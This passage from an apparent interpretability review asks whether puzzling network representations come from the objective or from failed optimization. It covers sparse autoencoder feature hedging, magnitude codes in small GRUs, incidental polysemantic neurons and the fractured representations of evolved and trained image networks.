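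A description-length objective does not always preserve the correct solution, though. When the algorithm could also change the architecture, it selected a 327-bit network for the same language, with a test loss 2 percent above the optimum. The change shortened the code by 252 bits and worsened the fit to the training data by only about 9 bits, so the objective favoured a slightly wrong network.

A description-length objective that gradient descent can minimize may have the opposite problem. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed one for transformers and tested it on deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s (parity). To tell whether a failure came from the objective or the search, they used a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The compiled network had a description length of about 870 bits,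 compared with 2.8 million bits for a network trained from random weights. Both classified every training example correctly, but on sequences outside the training range, the compiled network was always right and the trained one was right 60 percent of the time.

The search had clearly failed, since a far better solution existed under the same objective. In a smaller network with the same difficulty, Shaw and colleagues traced a possible cause to the part of the objective that learns which weight values have short descriptions. This part had several narrow peaks in the hand-built solution but collapsed into a single peak during training.

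### Sparse autoencoders and feature hedging

The same test applies to the tools that researchers use to look inside networks. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on another network's activations in order to find its features. It turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers a, called latents, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

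Here σ is a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest latents. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the two b's are biases, or adjustable offsets. The loss is the squared difference between x and x̂, sometimes plus an L1 penalty on the latents. Ideally, each latent responds to a single feature.

A sparse autoencoder's loss compares activations rather than features, because nobody knows the true features of a real network. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the activations while its latents fail to match the features. Someone who finds a latent that mixes two features might then report an anomaly in the network when the autoencoder caused the mixing.

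Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this on artificial data with known features. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 10 percent. Both features always have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. An autoencoder with a single latent and no biases can point that latent exactly along feature 1, but it then misses every occurrence of feature 2, for an average squared error of 0.100. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards feature 2 makes the reconstruction slightly worse when feature 1 is alone but much better when both are present, and the average error falls to 0.070.

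Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They plotted the loss for every mixture of the two features and found a single minimum between them, which an L1 penalty did not move. Minimizing this loss better therefore could not keep the latent on feature 1. The cause is that the autoencoder has only one latent. In related tests with two correlated features that could each occur alone, autoencoders with two latents recovered both features.

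In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues did start training at the true features. They used a matryoshka autoencoder, in which a small inner group of latents must also reconstruct the input on its own. The data had one parent feature and three child features that occurred only when the parent did. The inner group was a single latent for the parent.

When the inner group's error had a high weight, the parent latent absorbed part of each child's direction. When the weight was zero, the latent moved the other way and responded less when a child was present. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the features stayed almost correct. Since every run started from the same correct solution, the differences between runs came from the objective. When the children occurred at different rates, no single weight worked perfectly.

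### Too few active latents

An autoencoder with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. An autoencoder with two active latents per input learned the features perfectly. They started another at the true features but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved it away from them. Four of its latents took on part of the fifth feature, with a positive sign if that feature tended to occur with the latent's own feature and a negative sign if it tended not to.

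In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, they compared losses instead. With only five active latents allowed, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often rank autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations at a given sparsity, which here would place the correct autoencoder below the trained one.

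Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that, when the limit is too low, the true features are not even a local minimum for a simplified autoencoder without biases. Suppose latent i tilts by a small amount ε towards feature j. The slope of the average loss at ε = 0 is

−2 × P(A) × E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where A is the event that latent i is active and feature j is present, but latent j misses the cut. The strengths mᵢ and mⱼ are positive, so the loss falls as soon as the latent starts to tilt.

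The theorem predicts positive mixing whenever the event can happen, even between unrelated features, but the experiments showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between anticorrelated ones. The biases probably explain the difference. In the single-latent experiments with independent features, the decoder's bias supplied the average value of the missing feature, so a latent would gain only from the correlated part. The proof therefore supports the general explanation but does not predict the sign of the mixing in a normal autoencoder.

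### When the search is at fault

Correcting the objective during training does not always fix an autoencoder. In the 50-feature test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one run with a limit of two active latents and gradually raised it to the correct 11. Many latents were still wrong at the end. Training with a limit of 11 throughout had found the true features, and so did a run that lowered the limit from 20 to 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failed run to a local minimum, but it had only 5,000 steps at the correct limit, so it may still have been improving slowly.

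Dead latents, which never become active, also often occur because training fails to find a better solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two features that almost never occur together and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. One latent responds to both features and the other is dead. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, so training can get stuck. At best, the shared latent has a squared error of one half on each feature, while a hand-built solution with one latent per feature has none.

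Many training methods therefore add a term that pulls dead latents back into use, for example by training them to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. But a strong L1 penalty on a latent can also exceed the reduction in reconstruction error it provides, so that the total loss is lower when the latent stays dead. When Chanin and colleagues added new latents to autoencoders with a high L1 penalty, most of the latents died quickly unless the team lowered the penalty and gradually raised it again. A researcher can test which explanation applies by placing the latent on a known feature and checking whether it survives under the full penalty.

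Runs from different seeds may also produce different features. If their losses differ clearly, at least one run did not reach the lowest loss. If the losses are equal, the data may not determine the features, a problem known as non-identifiability. For example, when two features always occur together at the same strength, the activations contain only the sum of their directions, and any two directions with the same sum reconstruct the activations equally well. Other evaluations may not identify the correct pair, since Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common measures.

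The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers can't start an autoencoder from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the latents' directions overlap, which increases when many latents mix in the same feature. In the toy data, the average overlap was lowest at the correct number of active latents. In Google's small language model Gemma-2-2b, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, close to the number at which the latents best detected known concepts. Most publicly available autoencoders they surveyed used fewer than 100 active latents. The measure is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the right one, but it gives researchers a reason to check the autoencoder's settings before treating a mixed latent as evidence about the language model.

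## Small recurrent networks that store position as magnitude: a counterexample not yet settled

Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat short sequences and found that the smallest ones apparently record a symbol's position by the size of its contribution to the network's state, not by its direction. If so, these networks represent a feature such as "B is in second place" without giving it a direction of its own, which would be a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Nobody seems to have checked whether better training would remove the counterexample.

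### A code with layers

For each example, Csordás and colleagues drew one to nine tokens (symbols) at random from a set of 30. The network read them one at a time, then read a marker, and then had to repeat the sequence. While repeating, it received each token it produced as its next input. This is called autoregressive input, shortened here to "feedback".

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler relatives of the LSTM that learned to count. A GRU carries a list of N numbers, its state h, from one step to the next:

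hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here uₜ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The update gate zₜ has one value for each entry of the state, where 1 overwrites the entry and 0 keeps it. When the marker arrives, the state has to contain the whole sequence.

Suppose all the entries share one gate value, which falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 over three tokens. The final state then contains the first token's content at strength 0.891, the second's at 0.099 and the third's at 0.01, or roughly 1, 0.1 and 0.01. These strengths are enough to recover the order. For example, take a state with two dimensions and three tokens, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). Storing the sequence B, C, A gives

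h = 1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−0.6, −0.8) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (−0.05, 0.92)

To read the sequence back, the network outputs the token whose direction has the largest dot product with the state. It then subtracts that direction, at the token's scale, from the state and repeats.

| Step | State | Match with A | Match with B | Match with C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.05, 0.92) | −0.05 | 0.92 | −0.71 | B |
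| 2 | (−0.05, −0.08) | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.09 | C |
| 3 | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | A |

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. Feedback supplies the token to remove next.

If the scales shrink by a constant factor γ, each token outweighs all the later ones together as long as γ is below one half, because γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) is then less than 1. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified network with γ fixed at 0.4 and token directions learned in training. All five seeds reached perfect accuracy, so a pure magnitude code can solve the task.

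### What the interventions found

Csordás and colleagues had expected a linear code, with a separate subspace (a set of directions) for each position. To test this, they ran a trained GRU on two sequences and learned a rotation of the state that assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions for one or more positions from the second sequence's state into the first's. If each position has its own subspace, the network should repeat the first sequence with only the tokens at those positions replaced. A second version of the test assigned subspaces to pairs of neighbouring tokens.

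The magnitude test edits the state by addition:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E_new − E_old)

E_new and E_old are learned vectors for the new and old tokens, and sⱼ is a learned scale for position j, mainly an exponential decay. In all the tests, an edit succeeds only if the whole output sequence is correct. The table gives averages over five runs per size.

| Units | Task accuracy | Single-token subspaces | Token-pair subspaces | Magnitude |
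|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The single-token test is the strictest, because it replaces about half of the positions at once. The pair test changes one token at a time, as the magnitude test does, so it is fair to compare their results at 64 units (0.01 and 0.87).

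The magnitude test also succeeds at 1,024 units, where every position has its own subspace, so passing it does not show that a network lacks a linear code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gates in the largest networks make different groups of entries stop changing at different times, which gives each position its own part of the state. The magnitude test can roughly match this pattern because it has a separate decay rate for every entry. In the 64-unit networks, all the gates close gradually together. The case for a magnitude code at 48 and 64 units depends on the failure of both linear tests as well as the success of the magnitude test.

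Attempts to decode the sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks support the same conclusion. A linear probe recovered 1 percent of sequences and a small nonlinear network 4 percent. A newly trained GRU recovered 25 percent without feedback and 98 percent with it. A probe designed to remove one token at a time recovered 97 percent.

### What changes without feedback

The linear tests might have failed because the method does not work on small states. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training GRUs that received only blank inputs while repeating the sequence.

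| 64-unit networks | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Magnitude | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The pair test can find a linear code in 64 dimensions when there is one, so a fault in the analysis is unlikely to explain the anomaly. The control also links the magnitude code to feedback, as expected from the peeling mechanism.

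However, the networks without feedback fitted a mostly linear code into 64 dimensions and made almost no mistakes. This weakens Csordás and colleagues' explanation of why small networks use magnitudes. They argue that a linear code must distinguish every token in every position, which takes 30 × 9 = 270 directions (they give the figure as 300), while a magnitude code needs only 30.

This is possible because only one token can occupy a position at a time, so the 30 directions for that position can overlap heavily. A five-dimensional cube has 32 corners, enough to give each token its own. A linear readout can tell the corners apart because, with coordinates of 1 or −1, a corner's dot product is 5 with itself and at most 3 with any other corner. Nine positions then need 45 dimensions, which would fit even in the 48-unit network.

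Besides storing the tokens, the network has to write and read them in the right order. At 48 units, the networks trained without feedback did not solve the task well, and they scored poorly on all three tests (0.24 at best). They may really lack the space they need, or training may have had more trouble finding a solution at 48 units.

### Did training fail?

Several facts suggest an optimization failure. Only the smallest networks rely on the magnitude code alone, and they get 3 to 5 percent of test sequences wrong, while the larger ones make almost no errors. Csordás and colleagues report a single learning rate, 0.001, and five runs at each size. Even if 45 percent of runs at 64 units found a linear solution, all five runs would miss it about 5 percent of the time.

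The control gives a stronger reason for suspicion, because the 64-unit networks did worse with feedback than without it. Feedback gives a network more information, so its best achievable accuracy should be at least as high, provided it can ignore what it does not need. The comparison isn't perfect, because the same weights process tokens during reading and repeating, so the network must track which phase it is in to ignore the tokens during repetition. Still, the result suggests that a 64-unit GRU can do better than 97 percent.

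The magnitude code is systematic, however, which is limited evidence against a training failure. It appears in every run, with scores that vary by about 3 percentage points, and researchers can use it to change one chosen token without disturbing the others. We might expect a network stuck halfway through training to look messier, but the teacher-student networks discussed earlier also got stuck in regular arrangements, more often than they found the best solution.

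The 128-unit networks are harder to explain as training failures. They repeat nearly every sequence correctly, yet the pair test works only about half the time and a linear probe recovers only 31 percent of sequences. Networks of this size without feedback had a clear subspace for every position. However, Csordás and colleagues report accuracy but not loss, and two networks with an accuracy of 1.00 can still differ in loss.

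The simplified network with γ = 0.4 reached perfect accuracy with magnitudes alone, so another possibility is that the small GRUs make mistakes because their magnitude code is badly tuned. If so, better training might improve the code without making it linear. In Anthropic's toy model, too, the solution with lower loss was not the one researchers might have expected.

### The missing experiments

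The obvious first step is a learning-rate sweep at 48 and 64 units, with many more than five seeds at each rate. The sweep should also vary the length of training and the weight decay, which Csordás and colleagues kept at 0.1. Researchers would record each network's training loss and its scores on all three tests. If the networks with the lowest loss pass the linear tests, the anomaly was an optimization failure. If the best networks still use the magnitude code and make fewer mistakes than the original ones, the optimization explanation loses most of its support.

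A sweep can miss good solutions, so researchers should also compute the loss of a hand-built linear network at the same sizes. The corner code would leave 3 of 48 units, or 19 of 64, free to track the position and the phase. Researchers should assess the two sizes separately because three units may be too few for a GRU, in which case the linear solution could have the higher loss at 48 units and the lower loss at 64.

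Results on a similar task suggest that this is worth trying. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network with a built-in operation that shifts its stored inputs by one place at every step. The network solved a copying task with delays of 100 and 250 steps, while ordinary and orthogonal recurrent networks with states of the same size failed. That task has a fixed delay, whereas a GRU on the repeat task must also handle sequences of different lengths.

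An easier test would need no hand-built weights. Researchers could take a 64-unit network trained without feedback, turn the feedback on and continue training. If the network kept its linear code and reached a lower loss than the original networks, it would show that a better solution exists, as the optimization-failure explanation requires. If it switched to a magnitude code and reached a lower loss than it had with the linear code, the training objective probably favours magnitudes. Turning on feedback would disrupt the network at first, because it has never received tokens while repeating, so a single run that abandoned the linear code would be weak evidence.

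No published work appears to report any of these experiments, and no one seems to have replicated the original GRU results.

### Is a magnitude code linear after all?

A defender of the hypothesis could accept the experiments and reply that the code is linear. If the features are facts such as "B is in position 1", the state is a sum of vectors, one for each fact that is true. By Chris Olah's definition in Anthropic's 2024 note, features are linear if they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling.

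The magnitude code has the first property, at least approximately, since the successful edits consist of adding and subtracting vectors. The second is a problem because scaling a vector can change its meaning. In the three-token example, one tenth of the vector for "B in position 1" is exactly the vector for "B in position 2". This causes no errors in the repeat task because a token is either present or absent. If tokens could appear at one tenth of their usual strength, the network could not distinguish a B at one tenth strength in position 1 from a full-strength B in position 2. A critic can therefore say that the code lacks the second property, though a defender can reply that the task never tests it.

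Olah considered a third requirement, that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but he was not confident that it belonged in the definition. The magnitude code would fail this requirement, since the linear probe recovered only 1 percent of sequences. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (how a network stores features) from linear accessibility (how it can read them back). A magnitude code is arguably a linear representation, but it is not linearly accessible.

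Other codes can also fail a linear readout. Shi and colleagues stress that whether features count as recoverable depends on the permitted decoder, and even the antipodal code for two features needs a ReLU to work well. That ReLU recovers both features in one step, but in the magnitude code the second token becomes readable only after the network has removed the first.

Smith gave a more practical criterion in the discussion of his post. He used "feature" to mean a direction with a specific function in the model, and said that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of such features would be evidence against the strong hypothesis. A pure magnitude code fits that description well, because B's direction serves all nine positions and no direction means "B in position 2".

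The trained networks may differ from the example, which uses a single scale for the whole state. In the magnitude test, each entry of the state has its own scale, so the entries can shrink at different rates. If B = (1, 1) and the entries shrink by factors of 0.1 and 0.5, the vector for B in second place is (0.1, 0.5), which points in a noticeably different direction. A single shared scale also seems unlikely given the limits of numerical precision. With γ = 0.4, the ninth token would have a scale of about 0.0007, yet Csordás and colleagues found that the networks learned such codes easily in a 16-bit format, in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. They suggest that many redundant entries may work together to preserve the small contributions.

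If the directions differ enough between positions, the 270 combinations of token and position are just overlapping directions, as in ordinary superposition. Researchers could calculate the angles between these directions from the scales and token vectors already learned in the magnitude test. They could also repeat the test with one shared scale per position, which would show how much of the code depends on magnitude alone.

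### Direction and magnitude together

A later study by Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, did measure the directions. It examined a different kind of network, an LSTM with 128 units that repeats English words one speech sound, or phoneme, at a time. Each phoneme's contribution to the state became smaller later in the word, which did not happen in untrained networks. But the direction also changed with position, so that the same phoneme's contributions were similar at nearby positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

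Momeni and colleagues then edited the state to replace one phoneme, usually turning a real word into a made-up one. The formula from the GRU experiments worked in 63 percent of cases, and a formula that combined shrinking with a steady rotation worked in 72 percent. Edits that assumed separate subspaces worked in 0 to 17 percent, depending on how many neighbouring positions shared a subspace. The LSTM's developers had chosen the smallest version that repeated all of its training words perfectly, so errors on the training set can't explain why the subspace test failed. However, the rotation gives position a directional component, which makes the code look more like overlapping directions than a pure onion. Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network, so they can't say how often training produces this arrangement.

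Rotation and shrinking also appear together in a simpler setting where the mathematics is exact. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, trained networks to output each input again after a delay of k steps. Here the same input counts as a different feature at each age. In a network with a linear recurrence, the state is

hₜ = Σₛ Wₕˢ wₓ xₜ₋ₛ

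An input x enters along the direction wₓ, and every further step multiplies its vector by the matrix Wₕ, so after s steps the vector points along Wₕˢwₓ. In networks with two hidden dimensions and no nonlinearity, the best arrangement was a spiral, in which each input's vector turns and shrinks with every step. The number of steps since an input entered therefore affects both the direction and the magnitude of its vector, but the code still has both of Olah's properties, because the state is a weighted sum and an input can have any strength.

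A nonlinear recurrence removes this guarantee. Sharma and colleagues showed that features in their ReLU networks still have fixed directions when inputs are so rare that at most one matters at a time. In the repeat task, a token arrives at every step, so a GRU's inputs are far more frequent than that.

Sharma and colleagues also tried random delays, which are closer to the repeat task because the order of the inputs matters more than their exact timing. In many of these networks, an input's vector stayed on one line and shrank towards zero, so its length partly encoded its age. For each setting, they selected the network with the lowest loss out of 500, so a poor training run is a less likely cause of the pattern. They call the result preliminary, and networks with only two units can't solve this task perfectly.

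Selecting the best run mattered a lot in these experiments. Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each of 36 combinations of network type, delay and sparsity. Depending on the combination, 8 to 54 percent of the networks had the geometry they had analysed, judged by fairly rough criteria. They attribute the low numbers partly to the difficulty of training with two hidden dimensions. The small GRUs have far more dimensions, but these figures are still a reason not to rely on five runs.

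In a larger experiment by Sharma and colleagues with 100 hidden units, some of 1,000 networks missed the best arrangement and had higher losses, apparently because the ReLU blocked the gradient for negative values. Replacing it with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of the negative signal through, removed those failures. GRU gates also pass on very little gradient when they are almost fully open or closed, so a sweep at 48 and 64 units should include different starting values for the gates.

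## Different representations at the same loss: polysemantic neurons and networks that draw images

Learning-rate sweeps, restarts and hand-built solutions are all ways to find a lower loss than training reached. They can't help when the unexpected network and the expected one have the same loss, because then neither is an optimization failure.

### Learning rates that change the neurons but not the loss

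Researchers have usually attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, reasoning that a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with more neurons than features. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 ReLU neurons then had to recover the features from those numbers.

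They then activated one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one feature and 0.2 to another scores 0.8. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, in a way that Jermyn and colleagues could not explain. Every batch contained new random examples, so expected test loss equaled training loss and could not distinguish the solutions either.

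In one comparison, Jermyn and colleagues describe the losses as slightly lower at higher learning rates, so the cleaner networks may have had a small advantage. But a researcher with only one of these networks would have had no reason to think that training had failed.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which silence weak responses to interfering features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all the biases near −1. This left every neuron inactive and the gradient at zero, so they added a little weight decay to slowly raise the biases until some neurons became active. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the networks finished training on the original loss. With this start, networks at every learning rate became highly monosemantic.

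Jermyn and colleagues leaned towards the view that the solutions are separate minima, because the number of monosemantic neurons changed little once the loss had levelled off. But when some features were much rarer than others, the number kept rising long after that. Rare features hardly affect the average loss, so a network that is still learning them can look as if it has converged to a different solution.

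On another task, where the network had to output the absolute values of features that could be negative, the more monosemantic networks did have a lower loss. Producing them reliably took negative initial biases and either a high learning rate or less weight decay. The polysemantic networks on this task had missed a better solution, although their neurons looked much like those of polysemantic networks that had not.

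### Two features on one neuron by chance

Random initial weights can also make a neuron polysemantic when there are enough neurons for every feature. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a second cause alongside superposition.

They studied a toy model close to the one from 2022, with output ReLU(WᵀWx) and no offsets. Every input had exactly one active feature, and the loss included an L1 penalty of strength λ on the weights. Let Wᵢₖ be the weight between feature i and neuron k, and |Wᵢ| the length of feature i's list of weights. Early in training, when the features interfere little with one another, gradient descent changes this weight at a rate of

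(1 − |Wᵢ|²) Wᵢₖ − λ sign(Wᵢₖ)

apart from constant factors. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the second shrinks all of them by the same amount. A weight therefore grows only if its size exceeds λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²). With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when |Wᵢ|² is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. As the threshold rises, one weight after another falls to zero, until the feature has a single neuron left. This is usually the neuron where its random starting weight was largest.

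Sometimes two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature appears in the other's output, and the stronger one pushes the weaker one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an antipodal pair like W = [1, −1]. The ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes either feature off the neuron.

The shared neuron has exactly the same loss as two separate neurons, including the L1 penalty. Moving one feature to an empty neuron at constant length would raise its L1 penalty by up to 41 percent along the way, so gradient descent does not make the move.

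The expected number of shared neurons follows from a short calculation. With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

This ignores the features that lose a collision and move elsewhere, but counting places gives almost the same answer. Each neuron has room for one positive and one negative feature, so there are 2m places. If the n features land at random in different places, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is n(n − 1)/(4m − 2).

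Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was inversely proportional to the total number of neurons, and the predicted factor of one quarter was fairly accurate.

### Separating chance from a shortage of neurons

These experiments also show how to test the two explanations against each other. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause, features would stop sharing neurons once each could have its own.

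| Neurons (for 256 features) | Shared neurons expected from shortage alone | Shared neurons expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 64 |
| 512 | 0 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 4 |

Widening the network is an inefficient way to avoid chance collisions. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

Changing the initial weights gives a more direct test. Researchers can record which neuron each feature favours before training and check whether it ends up there. If chance is the cause, features that share a neuron should mostly be those that started on it with opposite signs, and the pairs should change with the random seed. Researchers can also start every feature on its own neuron. In this toy model, the features should then stay separate, because that arrangement is also a minimum of the loss.

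The tie in loss depends on the training data. If two features share a neuron, and each has strength 1 and is present independently with probability p, the pair has an average error of 2p², as in the two-feature example, while separate neurons have none. At p = 0.01, the shared neuron's error is 0.0002 higher. Experiments with features that occur together would show whether such a small difference is enough for training to separate them.

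The L1 penalty also matters because, if it were removed, a rotation like the one in the earlier two-neuron example could make neurons polysemantic without raising the loss. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons.

Chance pairs of features don't explain the polysemantic neurons in the networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained either, because most of those neurons responded to most of the 512 features rather than to two.

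### Mixed neurons in language models

Neurons in current language models seem to mix unrelated concepts less than earlier work suggested, at least in their effects on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

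One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, although the unrelated texts that activate it make it look polysemantic.

The low figure doesn't rule out incidental polysemanticity. In the toy model, two features that share a neuron by chance use opposite signs and are never active together, so the neuron would rarely, if ever, contribute both at once.

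Another recent estimate has the same limitation. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron that responded to dogs when positive and to aeroplanes when negative would count as two clean poles. Researchers could test whether chance paired the two poles of each neuron. If it did, the poles should be no more closely related than poles taken from different neurons.

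Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related patterns too. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had combined two unrelated patterns. Tracking the neuron through training could distinguish recursive generalization from chance, because a chance pair is already present in the initial weights.

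He also argues that superposition does not explain the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image model that supplied well-known early examples of them. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. With later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the polysemanticity. But engineers designed those improvements to help deep layers learn, so the more interpretable network may also have a lower loss. InceptionV1 may therefore be closer to an optimization failure than to one of several equally good solutions.

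Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives another reason to doubt a shortage of neurons. A method that splits a language model's weights into components found fewer active components than neurons. If the method finds most of what the neurons compute, the model had enough neurons for each active component to have its own.

However, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found some genuinely polysemantic neurons in another Qwen model, and these remain to be explained. Most neurons in that model had a single or clearly dominant role.

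### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares whole networks that produce the same output. It uses images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, with no set target picture. The software then changed the networks' weights at random and occasionally added neurons or connections.

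One line of descent produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks drew effectively identical pictures.

Researchers can also display the activity of every hidden neuron in these networks as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The evolved network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contained many more, which were disorderly and patchy, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

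Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it builds the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other.

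The loss can't explain the difference. The target was the evolved network's own picture, so the evolved weights have a loss of exactly zero. Training that started from them would leave them unchanged because the gradient would be zero. Gradient descent from random weights ended at a different solution from this orderly one.

An orderly network could also look disorderly because of a fault in the analysis, if its features lie along combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by examining the main directions of variation across neurons, and by changing the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked fractured, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. The contrast also held for two other Picbreeder images, and trained networks that used only ReLU neurons were fractured too.

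The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because the evolved network differed from the trained one in several ways. It had grown from a smaller network, had evolved without a target, and had inherited its symmetry from ancestors whose images looked nothing like a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave an evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that having a target matters more than whether the search uses gradients.

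The visitors' choices may also have favoured orderly networks directly. A line of descent continued only if random changes to its weights kept producing pictures that people liked, and the weight sweeps measure much the same property. A closer comparison would be to train many networks by gradient descent and keep those whose pictures change most sensibly when the weights change.

### Whether large models are fractured too

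Kumar and colleagues think language models may have the same problem, but their evidence comes mostly from the models' answers. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They concluded that it used different procedures for the two sums.

GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single procedure for addition, but it may instead have learned enough separate procedures to cover all the cases. The trained skull network shows that this second explanation is possible, since its output is perfect. But then right answers do not count against their hypothesis, even though wrong answers support it.

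A fair test has to intervene inside the model. For example, researchers could disrupt the part that adds pencils and see whether the model can still add chickens. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states mathematically the general point that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

The drawing task may also exaggerate the problem, because a network that draws a single skull can reproduce each side separately without increasing its loss. If it had to draw many skulls, it might save capacity by representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues propose testing this by training on two, four, eight or far more skulls, and leave open whether more data would unify the representation or only make it more disordered.

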